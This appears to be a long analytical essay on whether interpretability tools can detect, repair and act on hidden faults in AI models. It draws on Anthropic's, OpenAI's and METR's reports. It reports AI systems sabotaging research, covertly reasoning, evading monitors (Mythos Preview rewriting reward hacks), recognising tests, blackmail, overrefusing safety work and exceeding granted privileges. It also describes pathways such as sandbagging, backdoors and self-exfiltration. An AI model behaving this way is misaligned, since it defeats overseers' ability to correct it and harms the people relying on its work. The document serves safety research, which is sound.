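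Even if all these readings were accurate, most would only explain acts that already looked suspicious, without showing that internal tools can find faults nobody suspects. The monitoring of Mythos Preview during training is one exception. Anthropic flagged transcripts in which chosen features were more active than in 99 per cent of a comparison set, had Claude discard the uninteresting ones, and reviewed the worst by hand. In one, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead while a feature labelled as guilt was active. This is closer to the scan Amodei wants, but nobody knows how many bad transcripts stayed below the threshold.

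## Whether the methods will keep working and mature in time

A detection rate from a 2026 audit applies to that year's models. Later models will be larger and trained differently, and they may arrive before anyone has adapted the tools to them. A tool that catches half of hidden faults today could catch far fewer in the models of a year from now.

### Coverage and cost as models grow

Probes should still need little compute as models grow, but detailed explanations take much more work. Each model arranges its activations differently, so researchers have to train a new sparse autoencoder for each one, and Barez and colleagues describe fine-grained analysis of the largest models as expensive and sometimes intractable. The analysis also takes people's time. If the sabotaging agent writes 10,000 words a day during its four days on a doomed approach, and researchers need two hours to trace a 40-word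 passage, tracing the whole record would take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

The share of a large model's computation that people can explain is hard to estimate, because the usual figures measure something else. Sparse and natural language autoencoders have reproduced roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, and circuit tracing partly explained the model's behaviour on about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried.

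An autoencoder can also get a high reconstruction score while missing an important feature. If a feature is active on only one token in a million, it accounts for about a millionth of the total variation, even if it dominates the activations whenever it appears. An autoencoder could miss it entirely and still score 0.999999. An aim that a model acts on only when a rare opportunity comes up might be a feature of this kind.

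Circuits can meet a stricter standard. A circuit is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour without the rest of the model. Barez and colleagues describe a plan to start with looser versions of these tests and tighten them as the methods improve, but they report that current tools fall far short of the coverage needed for full understanding. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand may widen as models grow. Amodei likewise expects Anthropic's larger models to be more complicated than Claude 3 Sonnet. It is unclear whether designing models to be more readable can lead to complete understanding.

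More labour would not help with concepts that people lack. Researchers have to recognise examples of a concept to train a probe to detect it, and they need a word for a feature to label it. A model that is better than any person at some kind of planning may use ideas that nobody has named, and a labeller would probably give a feature that represents such an idea the nearest familiar name or discard it as noise.

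One response is to record a model's activations during normal work and flag whatever departs from them, which doesn't require a label. But a new idea in mathematics would also look unusual, so people would still have to work out which departures mattered. And if the model already had the unwanted aim when researchers recorded its normal work, the aim would be part of the baseline.

Tools can also stop working even if a model's size doesn't change. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions taken from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. The same could happen to a probe when a developer starts using a model for week-long projects instead of short conversations, so the probe's detection rate needs to be measured again for each new model and each new kind of work.

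### Keeping detectors out of training

Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this kind of training among the reasons people may lose the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning. Developers therefore try to avoid using detectors in training, as Amodei advises. Once training has rewarded every model for passing a detector, passing no longer distinguishes sound models from faulty ones, and detection rates measured before that training no longer apply.

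A developer who keeps a detector out of training gives up a training signal. Developers would be tempted to train on a probe that detects deliberately poor research, especially if they had no other way to recognise it. If they don't train on the probe, they have to improve the model by other means, such as better data, and then use the probe to check whether those worked.

This matters for monitoring systems already in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring agents inside the company. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. The company treats it as a separate problem to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide. If the later layers examine only what the probes flag, they will also miss whatever a weakened probe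 misses.

### Whether understanding can keep pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability partly by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to about a tenfold rise in a year. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

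The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but one kind of systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

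Interpretability has no equivalent measure. The nearest thing is a list of what researchers could read in each year, and how much of it.

| Year | What researchers could read | How much of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The circuit that continues a repeated pattern | One mechanism |
| 2023 | Features of a small language model | One layer of 512 neurons |
| 2024 | Features of a commercial model | Over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet |
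| 2025 | The chain of features behind an answer | Prompts of a few dozen words |
| 2026 | Activations translated into prose | Up to about ten thousand tokens |

On a crude measure, interpretability has kept up. The length of text that researchers can practically explain grew by a factor of a hundred or more between the last two rows, while time horizons grew by a factor of about 27. But the newer explanations are less reliable, because the prose descriptions contain invented details. An agent on a 27-hour task may also write far more than ten thousand tokens. If agents' records lengthen as fast as their tasks do, researchers would need to be able to explain a hundred thousand tokens by late 2027 just to cover the same share of the work.

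Anthropic seems likely to miss its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, even if the deadline is the end of that year. In *AuditBench*, internal tools gave the auditor little or no help on average. Auditors with natural language autoencoders usually failed to find the planted aim when they couldn't search the training data. Nobody has a list of the real faults, so Anthropic couldn't show that it had detected most of them even if it had. It can more plausibly make the weaker claim that internal evidence now often helps it explain behaviour that already looked suspicious.

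Amodei has since become more specific about how soon the danger could arrive. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. That would be between March and September 2027, at least two years before the earliest date in his bet on a reliable scan.

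AI progress is also speeding up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. At double the old rate, the five to ten years that Amodei allowed for the scan would bring as much AI progress as ten to twenty years did before.

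### What a delay of six weeks buys

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

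Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is much less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he reports that in his group's model the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay applies to one training run, and the company's other research continues.

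Both men can be right, because the extra time differs between Anthropic's interpretability researchers and developers as a whole. The researchers may get up to six more weeks to prepare their tools for the next model, which is useful if they are close to finishing something, while developers as a whole get a few days. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now wants its work to pay off in 6 to 18 months, so even six weeks is short by comparison, and security will take up some of that extra time.

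In September Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively, but that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Six weeks is little more than a tenth of a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. If he is right, a year or two of faster work will not make interpretability mature in time, and its value until it matures depends on what partial tools can do.

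### As written reasoning reveals less

Monitoring of AI agents has relied heavily on the reasoning they write down as they work. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report, based on 25 expert interviews, about how people's ability to oversee AI systems could decline (introduced in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). AISI then tracked some of the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of new models, and by December it had found that several were weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some weakened "faster than we anticipated".

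One of these changes is that models can work out more without writing anything down. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models it tested was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check work done this way.

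OpenAI has found a similar trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains, as rough indicators of how hard a model's reasoning is to monitor. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text produced by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both indicators imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Much of this change seems to follow from ordinary progress, because every developer wants a model that predicts text better.

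In March 2026 OpenAI had reported the more reassuring finding that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning and got worse at it with more training after pretraining. The November results suggest that developers should not count on this lasting.

Internal evidence becomes more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative, even if the tools do not improve. Suppose an agent sabotages 100 experiments. A monitor that reads its reasoning catches 70, and a probe catches 40 per cent of the rest, which is 12, so 18 escape. If the reasoning becomes less informative and the monitor catches only 30, the same probe catches 28, more than twice as many as before, but the company is less safe because 42 escape. To bring that number back to 18, the probe would have to catch about 74 per cent of what the monitor misses.

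In terms of the risk formula, the share of risk from hidden faults has grown, which weakens Segerie's case for behavioural methods.

The example assumes that the probe still catches 40 per cent, but the real figure could be higher or lower. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still has to happen in its activations, so a good tool might find more there than before. But researchers often use written reasoning to find examples for their probes and to check the tools' results. With less written reasoning to compare against, a false reading would be harder to notice. While many models still write out much of their reasoning, researchers could collect examples and measure how often the internal tools are right.

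### Handing the work to AI systems

AI systems already label features, and researchers hope they will run whole investigations. Barez and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks whether a model is hiding a gender bias. The agent chooses which layer and words to examine, then trains a probe to see whether the activations contain information about gender. It turns the probe's direction into a steering vector and tests whether moving the activations along that direction changes the model's answers. If such agents work, they would replace hours of skilled human work with computing time.

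The evidence so far is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite work in which activation oracles, one of the internal tools in *AuditBench*, gave investigating agents no clear advantage over behavioural testing. *AuditBench* found much the same on average, though a stronger auditor might have done better.

AI systems seem to do best when somebody can score the result. In the automated alignment research described earlier, agents beat human experts' first ideas at reducing well-characterised faults, which researchers could measure. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Interpretability involves both kinds of task. A computer can check whether a label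 predicts when a feature will be active, but deciding whether an explanation would reveal a new kind of deception takes judgement. Agents that pursue only what a computer can check might repeat Google DeepMind's mistake with reconstruction scores, and do so much faster.

Automation also speeds up capability research. If AI can take over a share *a* of the work and does that share *k* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

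1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*)

If AI could take over 80 per cent of capability research but only 50 per cent of interpretability research, and did its share ten times as fast, capability research would go about 3.6 times as fast and interpretability about 1.8 times. Understanding would fall further behind even though interpretability research had sped up. These shares are invented and could be the other way round, because much interpretability work consists of writing code and running experiments on existing models, while capability researchers may have to wait for long training runs.

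### Trusting what the automated researcher reports

Suppose an AI system labels a billion features and gets 95 per cent of them right, leaving 50 million wrong labels. People could check 1,000 labels at random and estimate the error rate to within about one and a half percentage points. This is a good way to find careless work, but it would almost certainly miss an AI system that labelled nearly everything honestly and mislabelled the 100 features that mattered most, because the chance that the sample includes any of those is about 1 in 10,000.

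Researchers can check some findings for themselves. If an AI system reports that a feature drives a behaviour, they can remove the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also ask for the same explanation in different words, or compare it with the results of another method. Barez and colleagues recommend checks of this kind for a less laborious approach, in which people ask a model to explain what it is doing. They cite studies in which models trained to disclose hidden aims did so with high accuracy. But a model may give a fluent explanation that has little to do with its computations, contradict itself when the question changes slightly, or mislead people on purpose.

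A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to check, because there is no feature to remove. Researchers could plant faults without telling the automated auditor and see how many it finds, which would expose an incompetent auditor. But an auditor that recognised the planted faults as a test could find all of them and still pass over a real one. Models under audit create the same problem when they recognise that they are being tested.

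Using an older, weaker model as the auditor reduces this danger because it is less able to deceive people, but it is also less likely to understand a stronger model's concepts. Developers might work up in small steps, with each model helping people check the next before they rely on it for anything important. A mistake at one step could carry over to the next, so people would need to test each auditor separately rather than trust it because they trusted the last one.

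Small steps take time, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip some. Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. It could still use the new model for interpretability during the wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which on Lifland's estimate would delay full automation by about two months. That might be long enough to train new probes and test them on planted faults, but probably not to find out whether an automated researcher would report a fault it had reason to hide.

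## Whether finding a fault leads to a repair or a decision

Even a tool that keeps up with new models lowers the risk only if developers act on what it finds. They can try to repair the model, restrict its use, or withhold it.

### A bad character and 120 good examples

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

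They compared the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features before and after the training to find out what it had changed. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of 44 test questions and steered the model with each. Ten stood out because adding them made the ordinary model misbehave and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. They think GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Because a malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, they think training on such advice strengthens the whole character, including its views on bank robbery.

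Subtracting this feature nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but reduced it less in one trained on bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). A follow-up that December, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked instead at features that the bad training had made less active. Restoring one of these, which is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in every misaligned model.

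The simplest repair needed no evidence from inside the model. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of correct code, a fiftieth of the number that had caused the problem, after which 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training it on a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5 per cent misaligned.

But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on correct code. The researchers suggest that correct code reversed more of the original change, while the health advice mainly stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

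After this second kind of repair, the agent that sabotaged its company's monitor could pass a general test and still leave bugs in scoring scripts. To find out whether a repair removed the cause, a developer has to test the original narrow behaviour as well as the broad one, preferably in situations unlike those in the repair data. Steering alone does not remove the cause either, because it leaves the weights unchanged, and the fault returns when somebody switches the steering off.

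The surest remedy is to remove the bad data before training, and here the internal evidence revealed a problem earlier than behavioural testing did. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, their behavioural test showed misalignment once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was wrong. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5 per cent of the data was bad. A developer monitoring that feature would have had a reason to inspect the data while the test score was still zero.

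This was an easy case, as the researchers acknowledge. They knew what the misbehaviour looked like, could produce it at will, and were studying a short, narrow piece of training. They also checked whether someone who had never seen the misbehaviour could have found the important features. When they ranked features by activity on the training data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were in the top 100, though it is less clear that anyone could have told which of the 100 mattered. Wang and colleagues also made faster progress with autoencoders than with simpler methods, which fits Nanda's view that autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

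### Adding a bad trait during training

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to prevent such changes during training. Researchers supply the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and an automated system writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite. The difference between the model's activations in the two cases gives a steering direction, called a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the researchers then choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. They worked with two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and mostly studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

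The researchers first trained the models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to maths problems, which strengthened all three traits. Subtracting the traits' vectors after training reversed the changes but also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training, then leaving it out afterwards, limited the change in character with little or no drop in MMLU scores.

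It sounds backwards, but a simplified example shows why it can work. Suppose a model can fit the flawed data only by moving one unit in the "evil" direction. Ordinary training alters the weights until they supply that unit. If the researchers add an amount *c* themselves, the weights have to supply only the rest, and once the researchers stop adding it

lasting shift ≈ 1 − *c*

With *c* at 0.8, the model ends up 0.2 units more evil instead of 1. Subtracting a whole unit after ordinary training would also cancel the shift, but it would do so on every token, including those where the direction was useful. This may be why the models became less capable.

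Preventing the shift comes closer to removing a cause than steering afterwards does, because the weights never take on most of the trait. But the model still trains on the flawed data, which could teach it something that none of the chosen vectors represents. The method also uses a detector during training. This differs from rewarding a model when the detector finds nothing wrong, but a developer who has used a vector this way should check the result with a different test.

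The vectors were also good at identifying harmful data before training. The researchers used them to score samples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the samples that scored highest for a trait acquired more of it than models trained on random samples, even after an AI judge had removed those that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining problem samples would be hard to spot by reading, such as romantic role play, which raised the sycophancy score, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged the model to make things up.

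### From replies in Russian to faulty data

In both studies, the researchers chose the bad data themselves. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in other languages is a better test, because nobody planned the fault.

In one conversation the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian, but the word does not seem to have caused the switch. Natural language autoencoders produced descriptions that mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions referred to the language of the coming reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language.

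The model seemed fixed on working out the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for small signs of where the user came from. They searched the data and found examples of this kind.

This is good evidence for the diagnosis, since the theory came first and the data could have contradicted it. The repair is less certain, because the case study doesn't report how often the model replied in the wrong language before and after one. The best test would be to train a model without the faulty pairs and see whether it still switched languages. Any user would also have reported this fault, but researchers would not have such reports to start from if an agent hid its bad work.

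Knowing the cause can also keep developers from making the wrong repair. In another test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. Someone reading only the transcript might suspect deceit and train the model to be more honest. Internal evidence suggested the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the number, so the researchers think it noticed the conflict but had not planned to mislead anyone. Training the model to report when a tool's result differs from its own would address the omission more directly.

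### Keeping the final check separate

A repair can also make the test that revealed the fault unreliable. In April 2026 Anthropic described how it tries to avoid this. It borrows a method from ordinary machine learning, where researchers train on one set of examples, compare versions on a second and keep a third for the final measurement.

| Part | What it contains | What developers do with it |
|---|---|---|
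| Training data | Examples that teach the model to behave better, unlike those in the tests | Train on it |
| Development test | A simple, fixed test that recreates the fault | Use it repeatedly to compare repairs |
| Final oversight | Monitoring of training and real use, and audits | Look for faults, without training or tuning against it |

Suppose the final layer detects the agent sabotaging a monitor. Under this scheme, developers would build a small test around similar sabotage, use it to try out repairs, and train the model on material that resembled neither the test nor the original incident. If the final layer then detected less sabotage, the improvement would probably have spread beyond the model's training examples.

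Anthropic's tests of its training monitor show why the separation matters. The monitor reliably detected about 90 per cent of a varied set of reward hacks, in which a model scores well without properly doing the task. The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them less noticeable. It got none of them below the level that would count as a severe problem in one attempt, but about 40 per cent when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning. A model trained against a monitor gets far more than 50 attempts to evade it.

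Anthropic says it looks for the root cause before repairing subtle faults. Mythos Preview's predecessors had begun refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, and the cause was an imbalance between training sets that made the model respond cautiously to certain styles of prompt. Anthropic corrected the imbalance without training on safety research. Its repair for blackmail took several months. It has chosen not to repair some behaviour, including unrequested whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied the causes enough.

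A technical error broke this separation in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes by letting the code that assigns rewards see the model's written reasoning. The same error affected two earlier models, and Anthropic also filtered some training data using written reasoning. Even without such mistakes, the final layer influences training indirectly, because developers repair only the faults it finds. Over many generations of models, this could favour the faults it is worst at detecting.

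### When a repair is not enough

If *r* is the chance that a repair really removes a fault, and *w* is the chance that the company restricts or withholds the model when it doesn't, the chance of an effective response is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*w*

In an invented example where nine in ten repairs work, raising *w*, the chance that somebody stops when a repair fails, from 10 to 50 per cent increases the share of faults handled by either repairing or stopping only from 91 to 95 per cent. If three in ten repairs work, the same change increases that share from 37 to 65 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect repairs to fail on the most dangerous systems, in which case the outcome depends almost entirely on whether somebody is willing to stop.

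Amodei hopes that internal evidence could catch a model "red-handed" in deceitful thoughts and so rally support for dealing with the danger. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that researchers could use such evidence to convince other people. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt makes the argument at length in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025). Greenblatt imagines a well-tested tool that reads a model's honest predictions from its internals. The tool shows that the model predicts an action would have terrible consequences that were unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can understand how the harm would come about, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doesn't think a company would take costly action on the basis of that finding or an unusually active deception probe.

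People who think misalignment very unlikely are the hardest to convince, because the same evidence should leave them with a lower estimate of the risk. Some invented numbers show this. Suppose a probe's alarm is ten times as likely with a misaligned model as with a sound one. An executive who thought there was a 1 per cent chance of misalignment should raise that to about 9 per cent, which might justify a delay. One who started at 0.01 per cent should move only to 0.1 per cent. If the model instead did something openly harmful that was 10,000 times as likely from a misaligned model as from a sound one, the second executive should move to about 50 per cent.

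A sceptic could also question the factor of ten. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which researchers started these autoencoders for a small Qwen model from absurd guesses about what the model was thinking. The resulting autoencoders reconstructed the activations nearly as well as normal ones, but 99.3 per cent of their statements were implausible. Nobody would start a real tool that way, but the result shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate.

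Rohin Shah replied to Greenblatt that researchers can use findings about a model's internals to produce behavioural evidence. His example was an image model that researchers could get to mistake a whale for a shark by adding a baseball to the picture. Similarly, researchers might use a circuit for deception to identify a situation in which the model would openly deceive someone. Greenblatt agrees that this would be valuable, but warns that people who search hard enough could probably make any model look bad. Shlegeris adds that the model would have to do something really dangerous, not just say what it would do.

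That reply works if the model will misbehave somewhere that researchers can safely observe. A model that waits for a real opportunity may never do so, which would leave researchers with only the internal evidence. Francesca Gomez, commenting on Greenblatt's post, was mildly optimistic even about this case. Doctors sometimes treat patients on the basis of a brain recording alone, because they know from experience which patterns come before illness. AI developers would need a comparable record linking internal signals to later misbehaviour, and experiments with planted faults provide at best the start of one.

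Greenblatt's most practical suggestion is to agree on the response beforehand. A company could promise, perhaps in a binding contract, to restrict a model if a named test gave a certain result. Executives would then argue about the test's reliability before they knew which product it would delay. The test would need a known false alarm rate, or the company would have a good excuse to break its promise. Evidence from a model's internals can also be useful even if it doesn't convince everyone, because staff who believe it can watch the model more closely and use the detector to compare repairs.

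### What internal findings have changed so far

The wrong-language replies are the clearest public example of research into a model's internals leading to a problem that developers could correct. The research pointed to faulty data, people could confirm the fault by reading the data, and nobody had to give up a product to fix it.

Anthropic made the larger changes to Mythos Preview's training in response to the model's behaviour. After early use inside the company, it added training tasks that penalised the model for gaining extra privileges, destroying things or going beyond its instructions. In some tasks the misbehaviour had already happened, and the model learned to admit it and avoid making matters worse. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the work, because such a reward might have encouraged the same misbehaviour in a better-hidden form. The most worrying incidents had occurred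 in real use, not in Anthropic's test suite.

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 for release, it experimented with three kinds of interpretability tool as practical aids. Using one of these, natural language autoencoders, it found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic then released the model. That may have been the right decision, because test awareness weakens the evidence that the model is safe but isn't itself evidence of a dangerous aim.

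None of these cases involved withholding a model or changing a rule because of what researchers found inside it. There are too few cases to establish how rare such decisions are, and a company can delay a model or alter a training run without publishing its reasons. But these cases give little reason to assume that better detection will lead to restraint. In the risk formula, it seems safer to assume that internal evidence will help with repairs than that it will lead a company to stop.

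Some rules already restrict the use of AI systems whose decisions can't be explained. Amodei gives the example of mortgage decisions, which lenders must by law be able to explain. In 2025 he argued that it was too early to require companies to scan the internals of the most capable models, because nobody could yet specify what companies should have to do. He preferred a law requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

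## How published risk assessments use internal evidence

Anthropic already discloses some of what Amodei wanted the law to require. Since October 2025 it has published reports that rate the risk from its own models, and they show how much of the argument depends on internal evidence. The parts on misalignment cover a model that uses wide access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by corrupting safety research. Anthropic gives priority to actions that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. Its ratings cover only its own current models, so they are much narrower than Carlsmith's estimate for all AI by 2070.

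### From the pilot to April 2026

Anthropic wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for later obligations under its safety policy. The report puts the risk from the models deployed by summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) outlines the full argument, which draws on capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring data and experience with similar models. It found this evidence strongly reassuring about harm that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without being detected, and less reassuring about other routes to harm. The outline doesn't list interpretability separately, though an audit can include it.

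By February 2026 internal evidence had a named place. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company made four claims:

1. Models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous coherent aims, meaning aims that a model pursues across many situations while avoiding discovery.
2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from that assessment.
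4. The model's limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

Anthropic used the same argument in its company-wide risk report that month, and in both it rated the risk very low but not negligible.

Internal evidence appears under the first three claims. It is one of four sources for the second claim, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. It is one of seven topics under the third, and Anthropic calls these investigations "exploratory".

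The first claim relies mostly on experience. Opus 4.5, a similar model, had been in wide use without warning signs. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score the training tasks for how much they might encourage a model to seek power, and none of the tasks it managed to score got more than 18 out of 100. Researchers had also found it hard to deliberately create models with hidden aims. The best-known such model readily confessed its aim until they gave it extra training.

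Behavioural evidence could miss a model that had decided it could not risk discovery and was waiting to act. Anthropic thought such a model was very unlikely to appear without earlier failures that revealed the danger. It added that it was "further reassured" by "the limited amount" of interpretability work it had done on recent models. It makes sense to use internal evidence here, because a waiting model's behaviour would reveal nothing, but limited work can't provide much reassurance.

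Anthropic used almost the same sentence in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, although by then it relied less on experience with earlier models. It now assessed the chance that the model would attempt harm separately from the chance that an attempt would succeed. To judge how likely an attempt was, it combined evidence from the alignment audit, early use inside the company, checks on training, earlier models and tests of covert ability. The audit included interpretability work, such as the steering experiments, but Anthropic did not weigh that work separately.

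The April report also describes five ways a model could become misaligned. In two of them, a task in the later stages of training rewards bad behaviour directly or rewards a narrow behaviour that then spreads. These two should leave signs in the data from those stages, but the other three may not. A bad habit from pretraining can survive, which is how Anthropic explains its models' blackmail. Training examples that look harmless individually can teach something bad in combination. A model can also deliberately produce innocent-looking data while hiding its actual reasoning.

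Anthropic monitors training data for the first two. It expects surviving habits and unbalanced data to do less damage, because it sees no reason they would produce a consistent, secretive strategy. Internal evidence could add the most when a model hides its reasoning, but in that case Anthropic relies largely on the view that its models are bad at hiding things.

### The August 2026 model

In August Anthropic turned this reasoning into a more formal risk model. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally, as they stood on 15 July. Risk here means the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations after safeguards have prevented what they can. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

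total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

The assessment covers risk from misalignment that arises by accident and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways. In two of them, a model undermines safety research, either by deliberately underperforming across it (diffuse sandbagging) or by targeting particular work. In another two, it helps later models misbehave by planting backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. A model could also copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without authorisation. The last two pathways involve harm to other AI developers and to governments.

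Uncovered risk comes from accidental misalignment that does harm in a way not on Anthropic's list. Anthropic argues in Claim 7 that the list is good enough that this risk is low. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system creates on purpose. Anthropic also rates this risk as low in Claim 8.

Covered risk then has three parts of its own:

covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

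Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it probably exists. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so it should show up during training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough that developers could plausibly miss it. For each kind *i*, Anthropic multiplies three terms,

risk*ᵢ* = *Pᵢ* × *Hᵢ* × *Uᵢ*

where *P* is the chance that the misalignment occurs, *H* the expected harm if it does, and *U* the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

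| Kind of misalignment | *P*: chance | *H*: harm | *U*: share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included with chance | Low (Claim 5) |

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the breakdown as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also objects that a context-dependent fault isn't necessarily the milder kind. It might appear only when the model is confident that nobody is training or testing it, or has a chance to gain a great deal. Such a fault could be narrow enough to escape every test and still matter in the situations where a model could do the most harm.

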